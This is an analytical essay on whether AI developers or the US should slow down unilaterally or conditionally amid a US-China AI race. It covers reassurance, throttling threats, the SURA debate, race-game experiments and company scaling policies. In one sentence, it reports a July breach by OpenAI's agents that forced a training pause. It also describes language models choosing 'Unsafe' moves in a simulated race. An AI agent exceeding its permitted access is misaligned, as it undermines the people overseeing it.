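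A rival learns much less from a leader that asks everyone to slow down than from one that slows down while others are free to continue. A common slowdown preserves the order of the competitors, which benefits the leader whether or not the danger is real. This is one reason Lifland wants the US to pause before it negotiates.

Published findings would strengthen the message, since outsiders could check them without having to guess what a foreign company's delay means.

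### Openness and exaggerated fears

Some of the fear comes from not knowing what the other side is doing. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, expects leaders to assume the other country is racing recklessly if they know nothing about its testing. He recommends regular exchanges on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control.

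Sheehan doesn't think these talks need trust. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but during a dialogue they can often tell whether the other side has really worked on it. He would also share some safety methods. If a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks the US would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

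Such fears may be partly responsible for the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger view, that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the real race to human-level AI is mostly between American companies. If that is right, American leaders could calm China somewhat, without giving up any of their lead, by no longer describing their work as a race against it.

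However, openness reduces fear only where the fear is greater than the facts justify. *The three main doctrines* also cites an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, who reportedly calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. If the account is accurate, openness would have confirmed the fears of a Chinese official who suspected this. Outside evaluators who published what American companies' unreleased models can do could likewise reveal a larger lead than Beijing had assumed.

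Sheehan also gives a reason to expect little reaction of any kind. He thinks each country will act on AI safety when it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. Over the past four years, without waiting for Washington, China has introduced the world's most detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. If its caution has mainly domestic causes, neither American restraint nor an American sprint will change it much.

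### An invitation to reciprocate

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood described how one side could start to wind down an arms race. That side announces a series of small concessions, invites its rival to respond in kind, and carries out each step on schedule even if the rival doesn't respond at first. The concessions grow only as the rival reciprocates, and the side making them always keeps enough strength to deter an attack. An AI coalition that followed this plan might announce a delay of two weeks, then a month, then three months, and let outsiders check each one. It would keep the chips it needed to resume at full speed.

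The plan can work only if the rival would rather have both sides hold back than race. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who regard the AI race as a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance cannot end a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma a state wants to stop if the other does, and races only because it fears stopping alone.

For instance, suppose a state values stopping together at 10, racing while the other stops at 8, racing together at 4 and stopping alone at 0. It should stop if the chance *p* that the other will stop satisfies

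10*p* > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

If stopping alone were worth 3 instead of 0, a one-in-three chance that the other state would stop would be enough. Jervis argues more generally that states cooperate more readily when they lose less by cooperating alone. A coalition could reduce that loss for an outsider by, for example, promising it access to the coalition's models. But if racing while the other stops were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected the other to do.

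Osgood's small steps are hard to reconcile with Kydd's condition. They limit what the coalition can lose, but a hostile leader could also take them without losing much. In the earlier example, they would convince the outsider only once they added up to more than three months.

The leader also has to wait before judging whether a rival will slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower that intends to slow down still runs at full speed until it has caught up, so its early speed does not prove that it has rejected restraint.

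### How Beijing has read the calls to slow down

The opposing view is that an outsider will see restraint as a chance to catch up or as a trick to keep the outsider in second place. Chinese reactions since July mostly fit the idea that it is seen as a trick.

Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that when American AI workers asked Washington in July to help slow development, China had spent the year closing the gap, building its own international governance body and betting on open models. In an essay in September, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, and that China's commerce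 ministry commented on the essay too.

China's foreign ministry responded two days after the essay appeared. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Guo also wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development together, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Castillo and Chan add that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. At least part of the Chinese state therefore says it is worried about the technology, while its diplomats reject the American proposal for dealing with it.

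Three Chinese experts explained the suspicion to the state-run newspaper Global Times, in an article by Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*:

- Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, said a leader wants everyone to slow down when staying ahead gets harder. He predicted that "No company will actually slow down."
- Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.
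- Zhou Mi, of an academy for trade research, said Americans assume that others would do to them what they would do to others.

All three experts see the whole debate, including the arguments against a slowdown, as an attempt to contain China. Their comments are better evidence of the view Beijing wants to spread than of what its leaders think in private. The newspaper chose the experts, and none of them specialises in AI safety; two specialise in trade and one in telecoms.

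Even so, their suspicion is reasonable on the evidence they had. A benign leader that feared an accident might propose a general slowdown and tighter chip controls, but so might a hostile leader that wanted to keep its rival in second place. By Kydd's standard, the rival cannot tell from the proposal which kind of leader is making it. Dropping the chip controls would make the proposal more convincing, but would also let the Chinese companies catch up sooner.

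The suspicion also predates the essay. In May, Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) described a meeting in Beijing where the columnist pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than ten years to build up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Second place, and the threat of throttling

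The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein conclude in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that reassurance will not be enough. They argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. Throttling means holding back China's AI development from outside, most obviously through tighter chip controls. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, describes an exchange in which the US gives up throttling and China agrees to pace its AI development.

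A rough calculation shows how such a threat could work. Suppose China values winning safely at 1, losing safely at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. Suppose it also thinks a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, whoever wins, and expects a deal to remove that danger. If its chance of winning is *w*, refusing a deal is worth 0.8 × (*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)).

| Situation | China's chance of winning | Value of refusing |
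|---|---|---|
| The race continues as now | 30% | 0.35 |
| The US slows down before there is a deal | 45% | 0.45 |
| The US throttles China | 10% | 0.22 |

In every row, China would reject permanent second place, worth 0.2, and accept an equal position, worth 0.5, even without a threat. The threat matters for offers in between, such as second place for some years plus a share of the benefits. If such an offer is worth 0.3, China accepts it only under throttling. An American slowdown before the talks has the opposite effect, raising the lowest offer China would accept from 0.35 to 0.45.

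Convincing China of the danger could replace the threat of throttling. If China put the chance of disaster at 50% instead of 20%, refusing would be worth 0.22 to it even without throttling. A pause might therefore lower China's demands if China took it as evidence of danger, but would raise them if it only gave China more time.

A threat also has to come with a credible promise to end it if the other side complies. If China expects to face US chip controls no matter what it agrees to, it gains nothing by agreeing. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking coordination, which gives China little reason to think a deal would end them.

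Sheehan opposes this kind of trade. He says the US should walk away if Chinese officials only want to offer more safety in exchange for looser chip controls, because safety requires genuine, sustained effort, which nobody makes as a half-hearted concession. This is a good argument about research and testing, where a company can appear to comply without making a real effort. It is weaker for a limit on speed, because inspectors could check compliance by counting chips and auditing data centres, whatever the motives of those who agreed to it.

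In *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander is more hopeful about what China might accept. Plan A is the US-China agreement in the *AI 2040* scenario. Alexander thinks China could agree because it shares many American worries and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The two countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together. The deal would not depend on trust, because each side would audit the other's data centres, and *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

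An equal ceiling answers the objection about second place, but it requires the US to give up its lead. Castillo and Chan report that President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Gan's agreement model avoids the problem by assuming that a joint pause doesn't change each country's share of control. Both countries gain from the lower risk, but the follower stays behind. Governments could agree more easily if the order were only temporary. Patell and Guest similarly suggest that rivals might find American superiority less frightening if they expected to catch up later.

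### Stopping alone: the dispute of autumn 2026

Much of this autumn's argument over whether to wait for China, or for anyone, centered on Alexander's essay *Against SURA*. He coined the abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition of SURA as the position that companies that take the danger seriously must stop, their employees should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, all regardless of what others do and "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway."

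Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in worlds where the race continues, and the most careful companies would need to lead it. He calls all such approaches Plan C, a broader category than the Plan C in the AI Futures Project's ranking. If the careful companies have already stopped and their safety-minded staff have left, that chance of survival is gone. He thinks a campaign to bring this about could even make a global pause less likely.

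Others reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a lead gives a developer room to take precautions. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that companies need some market power to afford them. His post carries a sponsor's message from the AI company Mechanize. Anthropic warned in June that one-sided slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

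Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may fail and that someone should prepare for that. But he expects reasonable amounts of stopping and warning to help both with securing a pause and with preparing for its failure. A few public resignations do not remove a company from the race, and they may persuade politicians. So although it could well be harmful for every careful company to leave the race, we can infer little from that about the effect of the next resignation or the next month's delay.

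In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises the objection most relevant to rivals' fears. He argues that Plan C is in practice the same as openly racing to win. As he describes it, the careful companies race to widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. In both cases, he argues, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that the bad side cannot get there first.

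Under Plan C, a benign company behaves just like a hostile one until the final pause, so its rivals can't tell them apart and have no reason to relax. The company gives up any calming effect to keep its lead. That trade is sensible if its rivals would not have relaxed anyway, but it gives up a lot if they are racing out of fear.

Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that worry most about alignment. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him accepting that those companies might fail to agree. The second choice is a partial agreement, so he opposes stopping alone but not restraint that leaves some competitors out.

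The AI Futures Project's proposal lies between the two camps. Like supporters of SURA, Lifland wants the US to pause before it has a partner, but if the talks fail, his Plan B is to resume development slowly.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In the version he defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and offers to adapt that definition as others join. It moves its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

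A coalition can limit how much of its lead it risks by continuing its pause only if rivals follow. Suppose it has an eight-month lead, reviews the pause after three months, needs a month to decide, and takes another to get training back to full speed. If nobody follows, it loses at most five months of its lead and keeps at least three. Without a review date, it could lose all eight.

The less lead a coalition risks by attempting a joint pause, the lower the chance of success it needs to justify trying. Suppose a successful pause is worth as much to the coalition as 12 months of lead, and the coalition loses *L* months of lead if nobody follows. It should try if the chance that others follow is greater than *L*/(*L* + 12), which is 29% for a loss of five months and 40% for a loss of eight. Alignment work done during the attempt lowers both figures because it is useful even if the pause fails.

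But the condition also makes the pause less convincing. With a review after one month, the coalition would risk only three months of lead, which the hostile leader in the earlier example could also do. A rival that wants to race can wait for the deadline and use the time to catch up. Moving staff to products has a similar drawback, because a pause that raises revenue is weaker evidence that the company is afraid.

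Carrying out a conditional pause is harder still. Alexander had treated it as easier to ask of a company than an unconditional one. Irving disagrees, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, which companies don't usually do. A rival might announce a pause and keep training, or stop large training runs but continue its research. One competitor might join while another doesn't. And since the first company defined the pause for itself, the others may not know what counts as following it.

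Suppose the coalition thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has really paused. For three months the rival releases nothing new. That would happen 80% of the time if it had paused, and 40% of the time if it was still racing between releases. The coalition should now believe that there is a

0.3 × 0.8/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%

chance that the rival has paused. If it resumes training, it has a nearly even chance of destroying a joint pause that was working. If it waits, it is slightly more likely than not to be giving its lead to a rival that never stopped. People inside the company who want to resume will find support in this evidence, and so will those who don't. Inspectors inside the rival company would settle the matter, but a pause that begins without an agreement doesn't come with inspectors.

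A single company also has a smaller lead to give up than a coalition does. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This favours Alexander's second choice, a pause among several careful companies, with a review date like Irving's.

### Who has reciprocated since September

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly said they agreed with Amodei, both by 14 September, according to Xinhua. Their companies and Anthropic then signed the White House Accord, which does not limit how fast they develop AI.

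Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. A commenter on the post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

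Anthropic's six-week delay only slightly contradicts Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, Anthropic gives up too little to change a suspicious rival's mind. Its experimental 14-day waiting period would be a stronger signal, if the company keeps to it.

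The delay is also a poor test of whether restraint spreads. Osgood's method depends on announcing each step in advance and asking for a response. Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November, after it had begun, and described it as a way for Anthropic to hold itself to a higher standard. Competitors have known about it for less than a week. Mowshowitz reported on 2 December that OpenAI also wants to pace, but Altman had already said in September that he wanted to slow down.

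Governments have reciprocated by talking, not by slowing down. The November agreement on human involvement in military decisions binds both sides equally and requires neither to give up any lead, which probably made it easier to reach. China has not promised to slow its AI development, but it has had no American slowdown to match, since the US government has not ordered one and has tightened chip controls instead.

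## What people and companies do when a race is close

Models predict that a leader grows less careful as its lead shrinks, and that evenly matched rivals can hold back together. Both predictions follow from assumed payoffs, so they aren't evidence of what people do. Few researchers have run experiments on how people behave in an AI race.

### A race with two pounds at stake

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them off as rival technology companies. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step, while Unsafe moves the player 1.5 steps and earns slightly more money in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players don't know which round will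 be the last.

Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner risks a setback, which wipes out everything the player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. For a winner who chose Unsafe in every round, it is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These payoffs reward undercutting. Take a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%:

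- If both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 units.
- If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize by half a step, with a 10% risk of losing everything. That is worth about 99 units on average.
- If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 units.

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

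Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, that players would be more careful at a 90% risk than at 60% and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players in a group added later, who faced a 10% risk, were clearly less careful than the others. So players responded to danger, but raising an already high risk made no visible difference. If governments behave the same way, evidence of danger would make a race less reckless mainly when it reaches people who had thought the risk was small.

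### Copying the rival

The best predictor of a player's next move was the opponent's previous move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. For example, a player with a 50% chance of switching if the opponent had just chosen Safe would have about a 65% chance if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

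If players do copy each other, that is good news for a coalition that shows restraint, because a rival that copies Unsafe moves should copy Safe ones too. But the experiment didn't assign moves at random, so the link could have other causes. Some of the apparent copying may just be pairs in which both players liked to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for such differences between pairs, and in it the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3, which could be chance (p = 0.057).

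### Ahead, behind or level

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 57% chance when one step behind. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113).

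The pattern also depended on what had just happened. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Across all situations, leaders were no more careful than followers, partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

Even at face value, the result doesn't show that a close race is more dangerous. The analysis fits a straight line to the gap between the players, so if the gap shrinks by one step after two Safe moves, the leader becomes more likely to choose Unsafe and the follower less likely, by the same amount on the scale of the analysis. A straight line also can't show whether, as the 2013 model predicts, players take the most risk when they are level.

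The game also leaves out enmity, which the 2013 model includes. A loser earns the same whether or not the winner suffers a setback, so no player has a reason to care how safely the other side wins.

### The evolutionary models behind the game

The game comes from a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues developed in *To regulate or not* (2019). They simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and some start with Safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time a developer compares its earnings with another's and tends to adopt the more profitable strategy, so successful strategies spread even though no developer works out the best one.

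Suppose the final prize is close and far larger than the earnings along the way, and let *p* be the chance that constant Unsafe play ends in a setback. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is Unsafe, each earns 1.5 times as much per round but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone would therefore do better with Safe play if

1.5(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 33%.

But a Safe developer that meets an Unsafe one gets none of the prize, so Safe play spreads only when the risk, *p*, is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, Unsafe play spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. Han and colleagues think regulation would help in this range. If the prize is a long way off, earnings along the way matter more, and the careful strategies can take over even at a risk of 60%.

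The three risk levels in the experiment fall below, inside and above that range. Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, rebuilt the extended model and report its predictions for developers that respond strongly to earnings:

| Maximum risk | Predicted Unsafe play | Unsafe play by people |
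|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The model comes close to the human figures only if its developers barely respond to earnings. At the best-fitting setting, a developer that compares its own strategy with one earning 50 units more switches to it 62% of the time, while random choice would give 50%. Because the model's choices are so random, the fit is weak evidence that people follow these strategies.

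### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People played in many different ways, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. Claude Opus 5, for instance, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

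The human volunteers only played in pairs, so they provide no evidence about the number of competitors. Pham and colleagues had two small OpenAI models race in groups of three to five, and found these rates of Unsafe play:

| | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Leading or tied for the lead | 20% | 84% |
| In the middle | 30% | 85% |
| Last | 33% | 87% |
| Three players | 16% | 84% |
| Four players | 27% | 87% |
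| Five players | 22% | 84% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, while GPT-5.4-nano took them almost regardless of position. Neither model took steadily more risks as the group grew. However, each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and the payoffs in each round also change with the number of players, so these results can't show whether extra competitors add danger. They also can't show how the models behave when tied, because the position categories group ties with clear leads.

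The results depend heavily on the prompt. Pham and colleagues sometimes described the company's executive as more or less willing to gamble. Models chose Unsafe more often with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. With the bolder descriptions, GPT-5-nano's response to its position reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the mechanical effect again, since a model that keeps choosing Unsafe tends to end up in front.

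Some models may not keep track of the race at all. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Pham and colleagues tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These experiments are useful for anyone who plans to let AI agents make competitive decisions, but they are poor evidence about what a company's board or a government would do.

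### Contests to innovate

Economists have studied close contests for much longer, but they mostly measure effort rather than caution. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants played firms. Each firm could pay for research, which moved its technology up one step if it succeeded. The experimenters increased competition by reducing what two firms earned while their technology was level.

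Fiercer competition made tied firms invest more in research and firms that had fallen behind invest less, especially when the time horizon was short. This makes sense because fiercer competition makes a tie less profitable, so a tied firm gains more by pulling ahead and a firm that is behind gains little by catching up.

This suggests that the effect of a coalition's slowdown depends on what a tie is worth as well as how close the race is. If a tie with the Chinese companies would be a disaster for the American ones, a slowdown that produces a tie should make both sides hurry. If an agreement on shared benefits or mutual security made a tie comfortable, tied rivals would have less reason to rush, but an outsider that is behind would have more reason to catch up.

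Data from real industries show a more complicated pattern. *An empirical model of fleet modernization* (2024), a study of Brazilian airlines, describes earlier research that found an inverted U, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Evenly matched rivals tend to innovate more to escape competition, but competition is more likely to discourage innovation in markets with a clear leader and a follower. Research on Dutch industry found a similar curve.

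Firms that start from behind don't always give up, though. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes Igami's study of hard-drive makers during the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. New entrants were more willing than established firms to make the new format, probably in part because an established firm's new drives took sales from its old ones. The leading producers changed several times over forty years, mostly when the format changed. An AI developer outside the coalition could overtake it in the same way if the next advance needs a different method from the one in which the coalition leads.

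All these studies concern speed. A firm that invests more in research may keep all its precautions, and no firm in the laboratory experiments could go faster by skipping a safety test. Experiments on risk-taking in contests are more relevant to safety. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of them, participants often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes more of the prize, although the results vary with the details of the contest. A follower might therefore cut its research budget and still take bigger risks with the rest, so signs that an outsider is slowing down wouldn't show that it has become more careful.

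### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have written down some of what they would do in a close race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, makes the company's promises to delay depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

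| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
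| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The first row is a written commitment to give up a lead. The last row is inferred from what the other three leave out. It matches the warning in the 2013 model, because the promise lapses when the lead becomes small and the rival is careless. Anthropic explains that if one company paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

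Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, released on 24 February 2026, added an appendix on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a forum discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argues that nobody would have read the old promise to delay as applying only if others delayed too. But a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

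OpenAI and Google DeepMind have included similar conditions in their safety frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

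In these clauses, the companies say what they expect of themselves, which is weaker evidence than what they have done, but the clauses still matter for a partial agreement. Anthropic's promise to use its lead to delay rarely applies today, because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. An agreement among those companies could make the second row of the table apply to all its members. But one careless outsider with a highly capable model would be enough to stop that row from applying, and if restraint had cut the American lead to two months, the first row might no longer apply either. The agreement would then need its own duty to delay, because Anthropic's policy would no longer impose one.

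### What companies have done so far

In the clearest report of shortened testing, the Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas some testers had six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts can be true, so the shorter testing period alone doesn't show how much safety the company gave up.

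Companies have also slowed down with rivals close behind. Sam Altman said the July breach by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. Anthropic delayed pretraining for six weeks and kept Mythos in-house for two months. Close competition evidently doesn't rule out every unilateral pause, but OpenAI stopped only after an accident, and both of Anthropic's delays were short.

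These cases are not enough to tell how often competitive pressure overrides caution. Companies announce delays because doing so makes them look responsible, while news of shortened tests usually comes from leaks. Their motives are also mixed. A company may hold back a model because it is dangerous, because it is too expensive to serve, or because competitors could copy it through distillation. It may drop a burdensome pledge and blame rivals for a decision it would have made anyway. To isolate the effect of a company's lead, researchers would need to compare how it tested similar models when its lead was long and when it was short, but companies don't publish enough about their tests for that.

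### From players and companies to states

A volunteer who lost the race in the experiment missed a prize of £2, whereas a government that fears a rival's victory may believe its survival is at stake. That could make it far more reckless than the volunteers or far more careful. The volunteers also saw each other's moves and exact positions after every round. If they did copy each other, two governments could do the same only with inspectors or very good intelligence.

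The company evidence applies better in one respect, since companies would do the development in any race between states. But a government can require precautions that no company would take alone, even while its side is behind. China did this with its registration and testing rules, although few of its leading companies had published any safety evaluations. A country's position in the race may therefore lead its companies and its regulators to act differently, and studying only one of them would mislead us about how the country will respond when the gap closes.
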